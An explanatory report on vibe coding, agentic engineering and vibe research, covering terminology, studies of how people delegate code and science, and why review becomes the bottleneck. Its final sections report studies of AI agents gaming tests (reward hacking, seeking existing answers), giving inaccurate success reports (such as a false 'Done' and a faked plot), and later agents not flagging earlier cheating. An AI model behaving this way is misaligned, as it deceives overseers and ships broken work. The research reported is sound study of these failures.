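# Vibe coding and vibe research: quality control when software and science are delegated to language models

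## What do "vibe coding" and "vibe research" mean?

Vibe coding means building software by telling an AI system what the program should do, trying the result and asking for changes, all without reading the code. Vibe research is its looser counterpart in science, in which a person chooses the question and judges the results while AI systems do the reading, calculations, experiments and drafting. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined "vibe coding" in February 2025, and others adapted the term to science within months. Both terms are informal, and people have disagreed about their meaning almost from the start. The disagreement matters because many people now use "vibe coding" both for software that nobody has read and for software that an experienced engineer has reviewed line by line, and evidence about the quality of one is a poor guide to the quality of the other.

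### Models, agents and the ordinary checks on software

A language model is an AI system that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text or code in response to instructions. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all run on such models. In a plain chat window, the model returns a single answer to each message. If the answer is a program, the person copies it out, runs it and reports any errors. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act over many steps. It can open and edit files, run programs, and use the output to choose its next edit.

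In the Associated Press report *Engineers buck against ‘vibe-coding’ label*, O'Brien (2025) distinguished two kinds of coding tool. Simpler assistants finish the code a programmer is typing, much as an email program suggests the next words, while agents have enough access to a computer to do the work themselves. Anthropic told the AP in September 2025 that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had coded for more than 30 hours on a single project for a London startup.

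Professional programmers rarely change a shared program directly. The project's files are kept in a repository, which also stores the history of every change. Each saved change is called a commit. Someone who wants to fix a bug or add a feature works on a copy and then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the shared version. The pull request includes a diff, which shows the lines that would be removed and added. A maintainer, who keeps the project working and decides what goes into it, reads the diff, may ask for revisions, and then merges or rejects the change.

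Most serious projects also have a test suite, a set of programs that run the software and compare its behaviour with what the developers expect. For a calendar application, one test might create a yearly event on 29 February and check where it appears in a year without that day. Developers can rerun the suite after every change, so it is good at catching new features that break old ones, provided somebody wrote tests for the old ones. A reviewer reading the code may notice other problems, such as a password in a file or a solution that works today but that nobody will be able to modify next year.

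### A post about weekend projects

Karpathy was already well known when he named the practice. He was a founding member of OpenAI in 2015, ran AI at Tesla, returned to OpenAI in 2023 and left a year later to start an education company. Nearly two million people follow him on X (Fortune, 2026). In the short post that made the phrase famous, he described his own habits. He dictated instructions to Composer, the AI feature of the code editor Cursor, using Claude Sonnet as the model. He asked for small changes, such as halving the padding on a sidebar, because he was too lazy to find the right line himself. He always pressed "Accept All" and had stopped reading the diffs. When an error message appeared, he pasted it back without comment, which usually fixed the problem. When it didn't, he worked around the error or asked for random changes until it went away.

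The code grew beyond what Karpathy could readily understand. The idea was to "forget that the code even exists", which he thought was "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects". Without the usual pull requests and test suites, the only check left is whether the program seems to work when its owner tries it. That may be enough for a toy with one user. In a post on 4 February 2026, Karpathy called the original post a "shower of thoughts throwaway tweet" that happened to name something many people were feeling at the time.

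Within weeks, people were using the phrase for more than weekend projects. In March 2025 Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who co-created the Django web framework, complained in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)* that people were applying it to any code written with AI help. He reserved the term for building software with a language model "without reviewing the code it writes". His definition does not depend on how much of the code the model writes. If a programmer lets a model write everything, then reviews it, tests it thoroughly and can explain it to somebody else, Willison considers that ordinary software development. His own rule for professional work was never to commit code that he could not explain to another person.

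Willison defended vibe coding as much as he set limits on it. He had published more than 80 small vibe-coded experiments, and he recommended the practice to beginners for low-stakes tools, with warnings about passwords, private data and any service that charges by use. He also did not want the phrase to come to mean irresponsible programming, though that is roughly what happened.

Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research group, objected to the term "vibe coding" for a different reason. In June 2025 he argued that it misleads people into thinking that software engineers just go with the vibes when they use AI tools. He did not object to the tools themselves, and told a conference audience the same year, "Don't code by hand", according to ITPro's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng thinks everyone should learn programming* (2025).

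The companies that sell coding agents were also uneasy about the label. Cat Wu, project manager of Anthropic's Claude Code, told O'Brien that she does not use it because engineers remain responsible for the software. Yet Wu also said of the work, "You're not looking at every single line of code", and so accepts much of what Karpathy had described. Willison's definition is clear when a person reads all of the code or none of it, but leaves open how much of a large change they may skip before the work counts as vibe coding.

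Dictionaries define vibe coding differently. Merriam-Webster listed the phrase as slang in March 2025 and described a coder who need not understand how or why the code works. *'Vibe coding' named Word of the Year by Collins Dictionary* (Mouriquand, 2025) reports that Collins, whose lexicographers base the choice on a corpus of 24 billion words, made it Word of the Year on 6 November 2025. *‘Vibe coding’ named Collins Dictionary’s Word of the Year* (Kolirin, 2025) quotes the Collins definition, which covers the use of AI, prompted in natural language, "to assist with the writing of computer code", whether or not anyone reads the result. That definition includes both Willison's careful programmer and someone who asks a chatbot for one function and rewrites half of it.

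### Names for the careful version

By the autumn of 2025, coding tools had changed enough that careful work with them needed its own name. Anthropic had released Claude Code in February, OpenAI its Codex command-line agent in April and Google the Gemini equivalent in June. These agents can test and revise code repeatedly until it meets a stated goal, and experienced engineers had begun to run several at once on separate problems. In *Vibe engineering*, Willison (2025) proposed that term for how professionals work at this speed while remaining accountable for what they produce. By then, he took "vibe coding" to mean the fast and irresponsible way of working. He described vibe engineering as relying on habits that good teams already had, including automated tests, planning, documentation and code review. He warned that without tests, an agent may report that something works when it has never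 tried it.

Willison half expected people to find the name "vibe engineering" stupid. Osmani (2026), a software engineer who writes about the craft, thought the word "vibe" had too many unwelcome associations. In *Agentic Engineering* he wrote that a chief technology officer would look worried on hearing that someone was vibe engineering the payment system. He also called "vibe coding" a "suitcase term" because people used it for everything from a weekend hack to a disciplined process with human oversight. He preferred "agentic engineering", the term Karpathy had favoured that week in his anniversary post. Karpathy chose "agentic" because the person now mostly directs and oversees agents instead of writing code, and "engineering" because doing this well takes expertise. On 23 February 2026 Willison added a note to his essay saying that Karpathy's term seemed to be winning.

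Karpathy explained the contrast again in a 2026 interview with the investment firm Sequoia, quoted in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* (Dubach, 2026). He said that vibe coding raises the floor for what everyone can do with software, while agentic engineering is about "preserving the quality bar" of professional work. But another of his remarks in the interview blurs the contrast. With the models that arrived around December 2025, he could not remember when he had last corrected one. He trusted the system more and more: "And then I was vibe coding." So a person may begin as a careful supervisor and gradually stop reading the code, without deciding to, because there has been so little to correct.

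The vocabulary has kept changing. A 2026 essay published by O'Reilly, the technical publisher, lists "loop engineering" and "spec-driven development" among the competing terms and proposes "AI-driven development" as an umbrella term for them all. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, had by then said that "vibe coding" annoyed him. *Vibe Coding*, by Martin Fowler (2026), probably gives the clearest account of usage in May 2026. Fowler, who has written several standard books on software design, observes that since late 2025 many programmers have let models write all their code while still reviewing it and caring about its structure. He calls this "agentic programming" and regrets that many people call it vibe coding, an example of what he terms semantic diffusion, the loss of a word's precise meaning as it spreads. He still thinks the distinction is worth defending because the two practices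 differ in how people use them and in their consequences. For example, someone with no programming knowledge can vibe code but cannot review code changes, as agentic programming requires.

### From "vibe physics" to "vibe researching"

Amateurs applied the word to physics in earnest, though the press treated it as a joke. On 11 July 2025 Travis Kalanick, the co-founder and former chief executive of Uber, appeared on the *All-In* podcast and described long conversations with ChatGPT and Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. He said he would follow a thread to the edge of what is known in quantum physics, "doing the equivalent of vibe coding, except it's vibe physics", and he believed he had come close to some interesting breakthroughs. Gizmodo replied that chatbots only remix their training data and cannot make discoveries in physics. *The Former CEO of Uber Kind of Sounds Like He’s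 Losing It*, by Landymore, was ruder.

*Microdosing Vibe Physics*, a post on the physicist's blog 4gravitons from 1 August 2025, grants that some vibe coders know how to program. But the author had seen no self-described vibe physicist who understands physics; the prominent ones were technology entrepreneurs and the rest were strangers on the internet. The post's main complaint is that vibe physicists divide the labour backwards, supplying the hunches and expecting the chatbot to check them. In the author's view, a language model produces plausible hunches easily but, at that time, checked physics badly unless the mathematics fitted a short program or resembled a competition problem. Praise from the chatbot then makes a crackpot theory feel sounder than it would have after an evening of searching the web. One reader, who had spent six months on such work, commented that the models call every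 idea brilliant and that the affirmation is psychologically addictive.

The blogger's complaint has held up better than Gizmodo's flat claim about what chatbots can never do. The blogger's low opinion of the models as checkers dates from the summer of 2025 and doesn't fit later systems, but the worry about someone who cannot judge the answer applies however good the model is. The term began as a label for people without the training to recognise a wrong answer, but by 2026 working scientists who had that training were applying it to their own projects. One was Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist who produced a theoretical physics paper with a language model.

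In *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, Feng and Liu (2026) tried to define the practice in a way that holds across disciplines. They credit Zhang with an earlier account of "vibe researching" in the social sciences. Zhang sorted research tasks by how far they can be spelled out as explicit steps and how far they rely on tacit expert judgement. Zhang concluded that agents do well on speed, coverage and methodological scaffolding, but struggle with theoretical originality and a field's unwritten knowledge.

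Feng and Liu describe vibe researching as a way of doing research in which a person provides direction, intuition and critical evaluation, while agents carry out the labour-intensive parts in response to plain-language instructions. They place it just short of full automation on a scale that starts with a scientist doing everything by hand, or with software that eases particular operations. The next step on the scale is what they call "AI for Science", where a specialised model such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, performs one technical computation inside a project that people otherwise run themselves. The fully automated end includes systems such as The AI Scientist, which generates an idea, runs the experiments, drafts the paper and simulates the peer review, for under $15 a paper and with no person involved. In vibe researching, agents take over the process of research,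 but a person still picks the question, controls the quality and answers for the result.

Their test for membership has three conditions, and an activity has to meet them all:

- The researcher hands over a task that takes several steps.
- The agent makes its own decisions between the points at which the researcher looks in.
- The instruction is in ordinary language, and the agent works out the concrete operations.

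In vibe research, a researcher might ask a group of agents to survey the literature on a technique, pick the three most promising versions, rebuild them, run them on an in-house benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) and return a table. The researcher inspects the work at intervals, not at every step. Asking ChatGPT to rephrase a paragraph does not count as vibe research.

Karpathy's vibe coder, by definition, does not read the code. Feng and Liu hold that "accept all" cannot carry over to science, because a faulty published claim can mislead a field, whereas a faulty prototype wastes an afternoon. They write that researchers cannot publish a paper they have not actually read. Vibe research as they define it is therefore closer to agentic engineering than to vibe coding.

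Their definition is partly aspirational, though. It assumes that scientists evaluate the work critically, but its three conditions do not test how well they do so. A scientist who glances at each checkpoint and approves everything would satisfy them. Their article is a perspective piece and does not measure how many researchers check the work carefully.

### Two meanings and the numbers that depend on them

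"Vibe coding" has a narrow meaning, building software without reading the code, and a wide one, any heavy use of AI in programming. This report uses the narrow meaning from here on. "Agentic engineering" means professional work in which agents write most of the code and a person stays answerable for its quality. "Vibe research" means research in which a person chooses the question and judges the results while agents do most of the work in between. Many published sources use the wide meaning without saying so. For example, Communications of the ACM's *Catching the Vibe of Vibe Coding* supports its account of the trend with trials on about 5,000 developers, in which those given GitHub Copilot completed over 25 percent more tasks. Copilot suggested completions as the developers typed, so they were not vibe coding in the narrow sense.

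Surveys use the term just as loosely. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, asked about vibe coding in its 2025 survey of about 49,000 developers. Nearly 77 percent said it was not part of their professional work, including about 5 percent who chose an emphatic no, according to Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025). The question defined vibe coding as generating software from prompts to a language model, which is close to the wide meaning. A Stack Overflow blog post on the results (2025) used a narrower definition, generating *entire applications* from prompts. Neither definition specifies whether anyone reads the code. Respondents may have based their answers on the definition they were given or on the phrase's reputation, so the figure cannot show how many professionals let models write their code or how many put unread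 code into use.

Counts of faulty "vibe-coded" software need the most careful interpretation. Researchers at Georgia Tech run a public tracker, the Vibe Security Radar, that takes published security flaws, finds the commit that fixed each one, and traces the affected lines back to the commit that introduced them. It then checks that earlier commit for signs of an AI tool, such as a co-author tag or a bot's email address, and uses a language model to assess whether the commit caused the flaw. The tracker recorded 6 such flaws in January 2026, 15 in February and at least 35 in March. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* attributed the rise to "vibe coding tools".

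A signature shows that an AI tool took part in a commit, but not whether anyone read the code before merging it, so the tracker counts a change that three engineers reviewed the same as one that nobody opened. Hanqing Zhao, who founded the tracker, told the magazine that even teams that review their code will miss things when machines write half of it. The count also omits much vibe coding in the narrow sense, because some tools leave no signature and some authors remove it. Zhao estimates that the true number of AI-linked flaws is five to ten times what his team detects. The 35 flaws in March are evidence about how safe AI-written code is in general, but they cannot show how much of the danger comes from not reading it, because the tracker does not count reviewed code separately.

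## Who does what when the work is delegated?

How people and models divide delegated work varies with the job, the person and the model. The common account, in which the person has the ideas and the model carries them out, doesn't always hold. Many self-described vibe coders still read some of the code, and by late 2026 some researchers were crediting models with the main ideas of their papers. People mostly still choose the goal and decide whether the result is good enough, but how carefully they judge it varies a great deal.

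### The loop for code

Delegated programming is a loop. Sarkar and Drosos (2025), in *Vibe coding*, watched recordings of programmers at work and divided the loop into seven steps:

1. Form a goal, or pick one part of a larger goal.
2. Ask the model for code that achieves it.
3. Look over the code.
4. Accept or reject the changes.
5. Try the result in the running application.
6. Note bugs and possible improvements.
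7. Write a better prompt, or fix the problem by hand.

Steps 2 to 7 repeat until the programmer is satisfied or changes the goal. Karpathy's version skips step 3, always accepts at step 4 and avoids fixing anything by hand. The tools in the recordings date from early 2025. Later agents repeat much of the loop by themselves, so a person may make fewer decisions, each covering more code.

Accepting a result can affect later code in ways the user doesn't intend. In one video, a user building an exchange-rate application asked for historical rates without saying that they wanted a range of dates, and the model built a date picker for a single day. The user accepted this as good enough and moved on. Later the user explicitly asked for a date range in another part of the application, but the new code again fetched only one day. The user blamed the earlier choice. Sarkar and Drosos call this effect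 "context momentum": early prompts and the code they produce push later code in the same direction.

### What programmers did on camera

Sarkar and Drosos found 35 videos, almost 36 hours in all, on YouTube and Twitch in March and April 2025. They analysed five of them in full, about eight and a half hours covering four projects: an animated diagram, new features for a live gaming website, a chat tool for asking questions about a program's code, and a service that tailors CVs to job advertisements. The programmers all called their work vibe coding.

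All the programmers looked at the code, though rarely line by line. They glanced at how much of the diff was green (added lines) or red (deleted lines), then at function names and the model's comments, and slowed down if something seemed odd. Reading this quickly depends on knowing what the code should look like. One programmer accepted a large set of changes within two seconds but often rejected other suggestions, including some that called functions that did not exist.

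Developers' trust in the model grew with each success and depended on what was at stake. The diagram's developer accepted the early code with little inspection, was astonished when a complicated animation worked, and trusted the model more afterwards. The gaming site's developer had 150,000 lines of working code to protect and planned to review even a simple information page before releasing it. A viewer objected that "code review is not vibe coding", which is correct under Willison's definition.

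The programmers took over by hand when a fix was quicker to type than to describe, or when the model had come close and they preferred to finish themselves. They also often stepped in when there were errors. Several used the browser's diagnostic tools to work out a likely cause, then either fixed it or told the model exactly what to change. The maker of the diagram refused to do this, citing Karpathy's description.

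The sample is tiny, and its members were skilled programmers performing for an audience. One skipped a test, saying "let's just wing it". But the recordings capture behaviour directly, which surveys cannot.

### Beginners and professionals

Everyone in those videos had programming experience. In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) compared three groups of people who said they vibe code: 54 with no programming training, 54 novices and 54 professionals. They recruited the 162 participants through Prolific, an online panel, and ran the main questionnaire in February 2026.

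The groups largely agreed that the code was useful for quick prototypes but often flawed, but they dealt with the flaws differently. About 45 percent of professionals said they always check AI-generated code before using it, and the only people who reported never checking were non-developers. Non-developers were also more likely than professionals to respond to an error with another prompt instead of debugging. They agreed more strongly that they sometimes give up on debugging because they cannot understand the code, with a median answer of 4 on a five-point scale, compared with 3 for novices and 2 for professionals.

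The survey found no significant difference between the three groups in how much they leave checking to the AI. The median answer in each group was agreement with the statement "I ask the AI to find or fix its own mistakes". Professionals seem to hand over checking about as readily as beginners do, though they are better placed to respond when the model fails to find a mistake.

After Fawzy and colleagues controlled for how long people had used the tools and how many hours a week they spent vibe coding and coding without AI, being a professional no longer predicted how often somebody checked. People who spent more hours coding without AI did check more often, and they reprompted less. This fits the idea that programming practice makes checking possible, though people inclined to check may also be the ones who like writing code themselves. Among the non-developers, 46 percent never coded without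 AI.

These answers are self-reports, and the differences between groups are modest. The researchers could match 96 people to a screening four weeks earlier, in which 25 of them had put themselves in a different experience group. Three quarters of the sample used ChatGPT and fewer than one in ten used Cursor, so the results may describe work in a chat window better than work with agents.

*Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) found a similar loop in a larger body of writing. It reviewed 266 sources published up to 9 September 2026, of which 76 were peer-reviewed and the rest were preprints, blog posts, guides and similar material. Among the 172 sources that described workflows, 57 percent reported a loop in which errors go back into the next prompt, and 48 percent reported tests or other systematic checks. That is more checking than Karpathy's post suggests,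 partly because many of the sources use "vibe coding" in its wide sense.

Forty-nine sources described sessions in which people kept prompting and patching without getting closer to a working program. Practitioners also differed in how they experienced supervising the tool. One quoted in the review said that leaving syntax to it "frees up brain space", while another was more mentally exhausted because of the constant reviewing.

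The review is better evidence about what people report than about what works. Excluding sources on AI-assisted programming in general, Siddeeq and colleagues counted 334 reports of particular workflow patterns, only 44 of which included an empirical evaluation. They could not determine which workflow produces better software.

### The loop for research

Feng and Liu propose a similar loop for science. The researcher gives an instruction, and the agent plans the work, does it and presents the result. The researcher then evaluates it and accepts it, asks for a revision or changes direction. A project consists of many such cycles. The table combines their division of labour with the questions they want the researcher to ask along the way.

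| Stage | Who does it | What the person should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Person | Is this worth finding out? |
| Reviewing the literature | Agent, with guidance | Are the papers real, are the summaries accurate, and is anything important missing? |
| Designing the experiment | Person and agent | Will this answer the question? |
| Writing and running the code | Agent, with review | Does the code match the intended design? Has test data leaked into training? |
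| Analysing the data | Agent, with direction | Do the numbers make sense, and do they fit earlier work? |
| Drafting the paper | Agent, with editing | Does the evidence support every claim, and are the citations correct? |
| Final control and responsibility | Person | Can I defend every conclusion? |

Feng and Liu want scrutiny to vary with the task. A researcher can accept a formatting change at a glance but should verify a statistical claim carefully. They think the most important instruction is often to stop. When an experiment fails, the method may be bad, the test may be badly built, or the failure may be a discovery, and they expect the researcher to decide which from knowledge of the field.

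Feng and Liu also advise keeping the agent's runs short between checkpoints, because agents' long plans tend to go wrong. Part of their evidence is a test in which GPT-4 produced workable plans only about 12 percent of the time. That model is now several generations old, so the figure is weak evidence for how long a run should be today, though the advice may be sound. Feng and Liu call their scheme a conceptual framework, not a validated method, and list a controlled test of vibe research as future work.

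Sources differ on how well the researcher must understand what the agent did. Feng and Liu ask for an understanding of the code's main design choices and of how it might fail. Ben Dichter, who founded a neuroscience software consultancy, is stricter. In The Transmitter's *Should neuroscientists ‘vibe code’?*, he argues that a named person should be able to defend the logic of every line. He gives the example of an agent that smooths brain-scan data in a particular way because its training data contained many similar analyses. If the laboratory cannot explain that choice, it cannot tell whether the choice suits its own experiment. Dichter's standard would catch more errors of this kind, but meeting it would take up much of the time that delegation saves.

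### When the model has the idea

Feng and Liu leave the ideas entirely to the person. Experts were reporting a similar division of work in September 2025, when the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson described working with GPT-5 (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model gave a wrong answer, Aaronson explained how he knew it was wrong, and after a few rounds he had something better. He thought the model almost certainly could not write a good research paper by itself, but could help an expert who was stuck.

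By November 2026 some experts were describing a very different division of work. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, 2026) solved a problem that had been open for decades. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network. The paper's algorithm finds one without random choices, in time proportional to the size of the network. Aaronson (November 2026), in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen", relayed the three researchers' statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The researchers said that they had verified, simplified and clarified the work.

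Most cases from that month are harder to sort. *Finding and Certifying Weighted Minimum Cuts with Cut Queries* (2026) is about finding the links with the smallest total weight whose removal splits a network in two. Its statement on AI use traces each idea, but it would still be difficult to say who had "the idea" for the paper. For one result, the author already had a proof for networks in which every point is linked to every other. GPT-6 Astra extended it to networks in general and devised a new tool in the process. Another result began with a remark by a colleague, Paweł Gawrychowski. The author wondered whether it could lead to a new algorithm and asked the model to try, and the model quickly wrote up one of the proofs needed. Claude Opus 5.5 then did most of the work of putting the results into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, while GPT-6 Astra reviewed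 each session's output.

Other researchers kept the ideas and delegated the rest. The physicist Nathaniel Craig had a strategy for defining the Standard Model, the theory of the known elementary particles, on a grid of points in space and time, but he had not been able to prove that it worked in every case it needed to cover. GPT-6 Astra took the lead on the detailed proof, according to Newsroom America's *Physicist Proposes Candidate Lattice Definition of the Standard Model* (2026). Craig was a visiting scientist at OpenAI and described the work on the company's blog. *Randomized MST Certification beyond Cacti* (2026) instead reports using models to check and review the results and to help write the text.

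These accounts all come from the people involved, and researchers have no agreed measure of what counts as a main idea. The accounts are still enough to refute the claim that models only execute.

If a model can supply the method, the person's description of the problem matters more. In *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization*, Rybin (2026) chose open problems from public collections, such as finding the best schedule under a set of constraints. Rybin gave each one to a single agent with the same three-sentence prompt, which asked for the best provable bounds and told the agent to design its own algorithms. The agent ran for about 30 minutes on average, and Rybin reports that it outperformed all human-designed software.

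Rybin also gave the model an image-recognition network and asked it to minimise a numerical measure of the network's errors on its training images. The resulting network classified every training image correctly but only about 70 percent of new images, compared with 85 percent for the baseline. The model had improved the measure it was asked to minimise, but somebody who wants to recognise images needs accuracy on new ones.

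People often don't know what they want until they reject something the model has produced. In Sarkar and Drosos's recordings, the developer of the CV service removed a "completion rate" box that the model had added unasked, and noticed that there was no login button. The gaming site's developer struggled to describe a feature for matching players and wondered how the AI could deliver it "if I don't even know" what it should be.

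Mathematical research needs the same kind of judgement, even when a computer checks the proofs. *What comes with cheap math?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes two months of vibe research, mostly with Claude Opus 4.8, on when people can justifiably trust an AI. The writer had Claude verify everything in Lean but had not read the Lean proofs, or even the formal statements of the theorems. Instead, the writer questioned the models about whether each formal theorem matched the claim in English, which several times exposed large gaps. A person also has to judge whether the English captures the original intuition and whether the intuition fits the real world, because Lean can't check either. The writer was not confident that this was faster than doing the research the old way.

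### An agent as another team

Willison's earlier rule was never to commit code he could not explain to somebody else. In May 2026, he admitted in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like* (Willison, 2026) that he no longer reviewed every line his agents wrote, even for production software, which other people depend on. His example was a small web service that looks something up in a database and returns the answer. He knew Claude Code would get this right, and he had it write tests and documentation too. But he had not read the code, and he felt guilty about using it.

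Willison defends the habit by comparing it with life in a large organisation. If another team provides a service that resizes images, he does not read its source code unless something goes wrong. He reads the instructions, resizes a few images and gets on with his own work. He had begun to treat agents the same way.

Willison acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because a team of people is accountable for its work and has a reputation to lose, whereas "Claude Code does not have a professional reputation!" He also sees a risk of what safety engineers call the normalisation of deviance, in which people get used to breaking a rule because nothing bad has happened yet. Each time code he hasn't read turns out to be fine, he becomes more likely to trust the agent when he should not.

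An agent's code is also new each time, whereas a team has probably reviewed its image service, and other teams may have used it for months, before Willison does. An agent's record on simple database lookups is a good reason to trust it with the next one, but a much weaker reason to trust it with a job such as payments. Willison's 25 years of experience help him tell such jobs apart, but a beginner who copied his habit would lack that protection. Even Willison's successes are less reassuring than they look, because code he has not read may contain a mistake that no user has run into yet.

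## Why is checking the weak point?

Delegation speeds up writing code and papers far more than it speeds up checking them. Work that one person could once read in full now arrives faster than anyone can read it. Much of it looks finished, and it often comes with a claim that everything works.

### More output than anyone can review

An escaped defect is an error that passes every check and reaches users or readers. Suppose a team finishes n items a week, such as pull requests or data analyses, and each has a probability p of being defective. Reviewers look at a share r of the items and catch the defect in a defective item with probability c. The expected number of escaped defects a week is:

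E = n × p × (1 − r × c)

Here n × p is the number of defective items, and r × c is the share of them that review stops.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a team finishes 10 items a week before delegating, and one in five is defective (p = 0.2). Reviewers read everything (r = 1) and catch 70 percent of the defects (c = 0.7), so E = 10 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.6 escaped defects a week. Agents then raise output to 50 items a week and halve the defect rate to p = 0.1. The reviewers still have time for only 10 items, so r falls to 0.2 and E rises to 50 × 0.1 × 0.86 = 4.3, about seven times as many. To keep E at 0.6, the agents would have to reduce p to about 1.4 percent.

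The share of items that go out with a defect has risen from 6 percent to 8.6 percent, although the agents make half as many mistakes per item. A team that gets five times as much done might accept a few more defects in total, but here the average item is also worse.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) looks for signs of this strain in the open-source AI projects of 224 organisations. It compares pull requests merged in early 2024, before coding agents were common, with those merged between late 2025 and mid-2026. In the later period, the median regular contributor submitted 183 percent more code. People still formally reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, as they had in 2024, and a somewhat smaller share of those that did. But the number of review comments per thousand lines fell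 to 36 percent of its 2024 level for pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46 percent for the rest.

In the formula's terms, r held up and c may have fallen. Comments are only a rough measure of attention, since cleaner code also needs fewer of them, and Bodkin and colleagues caution that a drop in comments does not prove that people understand less. Review did become less common for accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in some quarter, mostly by automated means. The share of their pull requests that people reviewed fell from about half in early 2024 to below 30 percent later, though only to about 40 percent among projects active throughout the period.

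Willison thinks the whole routine of software development evolved around programmers writing a few hundred lines of code a day. He asks what else breaks when someone goes from 200 lines a day to 2,000.

### Checkers that miss the same errors

An obvious response is to add more checkers, especially AI ones, which are cheap. If each of k checkers independently misses an error with probability q, they all miss it with probability q^k. Three independent checkers that each miss 20 percent of errors would together miss only 0.8 percent.

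Checkers are rarely independent, though. Suppose that a share s of errors falls in a shared blind spot, where every checker misses them, and that the checkers are independent on the rest. The miss rate is then:

s + (1 − s) × q^k

With q = 0.2, k = 3 and s = 0.05, it is about 5.8 percent, seven times the figure for independent checkers. Ten checkers would lower it to 5.0 percent, and no number of checkers could bring it below that.

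A faulty instruction can give reviewers a shared blind spot. If someone requests a program that calculates drug doses but specifies the wrong unit, every reviewer who compares the code with the request will approve it. Models can also miss the same error for less obvious reasons, as three did with an error in a paper that a scientist had delegated to AI.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture did so substantially more often. More accurate models did too, which suggests that as models improve, their remaining errors become more alike.

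Using models from different developers does not guarantee independence either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect positive one. Human forecasters' errors usually have a correlation between 0.1 and 0.3. Consulting all three models was only slightly more informative than consulting one.

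Neither result gives a value for s in code review. Forecasters who rely on the same public information will be surprised by the same events, whereas any reviewer can find a bug in the code itself. GPT-4o is also an old model. Still, it would be unwise to assume that three AI reviewers are as good as three independent ones.

### Passing the test without doing the job

Developers train coding models partly by trial and error. The model receives a copy of a software project and a description of a problem, and its score depends on whether its solution passes a hidden test suite. Training then strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. If the tests cover only three inputs, a program that stores the three expected answers scores as well as one that calculates them. Researchers call this kind of shortcut reward hacking. The same problem can arise when a user tells an agent to "make the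 tests pass", because the agent can do that without fixing the code properly. Even without such shortcuts, tests miss much of what a maintainer would object to.

Current models do this at very different rates. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found rates from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. All three models date from 2025. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) gave 17 models 38 research tasks each and told them to reach a passing score, but did not suggest cheating. The models gamed the scoring in 105 of the 646 sessions, about 16 percent, and every model did so at least three times.

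In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) found that nearly every model tested tried to find an existing answer instead of working one out. The models did this rarely on easy problems and mostly on the hardest. Gui deliberately chose problems hard enough to provoke this behavior, so the study doesn't show how often it happens in routine work.

Two small studies of more ordinary coding are reassuring about the tests themselves. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested agents on small, purpose-built projects that each contained a correct solution, a shortcut that looked finished and a check hidden from the agent. Most of the 14 agent set-ups had no runs out of 12 in which the agent took the shortcut and reported the job as done. The worst two, Codex and Gemini CLI, had two such runs each. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes a trial in which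 none of four coding agents marked a test to be skipped across 504 steps.

In 13 confirmed cases, agents in that second trial exaggerated what they had achieved. In one, an agent reported in its closing message that its one test passed, but the work failed all three hidden tests.

### Reports of success that the work has not earned

In everyday work, inaccurate reports by agents seem to be a more common problem than gamed tests. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with logs of what the agents had done. In 162 of the reports, or 37 percent, at least one claim was false or went beyond what the log supported. The standard is strict, and a wrong count of to-do items makes a report unfaithful just as a false claim that a repair is live does. Still, 13 percent of the reports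 had three or more false or unsupported claims.

Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. About 69 percent overstated the success of the work. The agents had often done real work. In one session, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had used the wrong repository, so the pull request the user cared about was unchanged. In another, an agent tested a plug-in against a stand-in for the real program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user the plug-in should start normally, but it froze on the user's next attempt.

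Both reports were more convincing because the tests passed, but neither set of tests covered what the agent claimed. A reviewer who believes such a report may decide not to review the item, so false reports can lower r as well as mislead the people who read them. The same problem occurs in research. The model that Schwartz used for his physics paper faked a plot and presented it as finished.

Reports can mislead later agents too. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* observes that AI systems continuing a project often don't point out an earlier system's cheating, probably in part because they believed its misleading write-up. If so, agents that work from the same report can miss the same problems even when they run on quite different models.

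*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026. It counted 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work, and 22.6 percent of them involved inaccurate reports. Such episodes became less common over time, while the share involving inaccurate reports grew. That share could have grown without inaccurate reports becoming more frequent, if other kinds of failure declined faster.

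When the log recorded a problem being resolved, the agent had usually acted only after the developer objected. Agents corrected themselves without prompting in 3 percent of those cases. Tang and colleagues could count only problems that a developer mentioned, so their data omit false reports that everyone believed.

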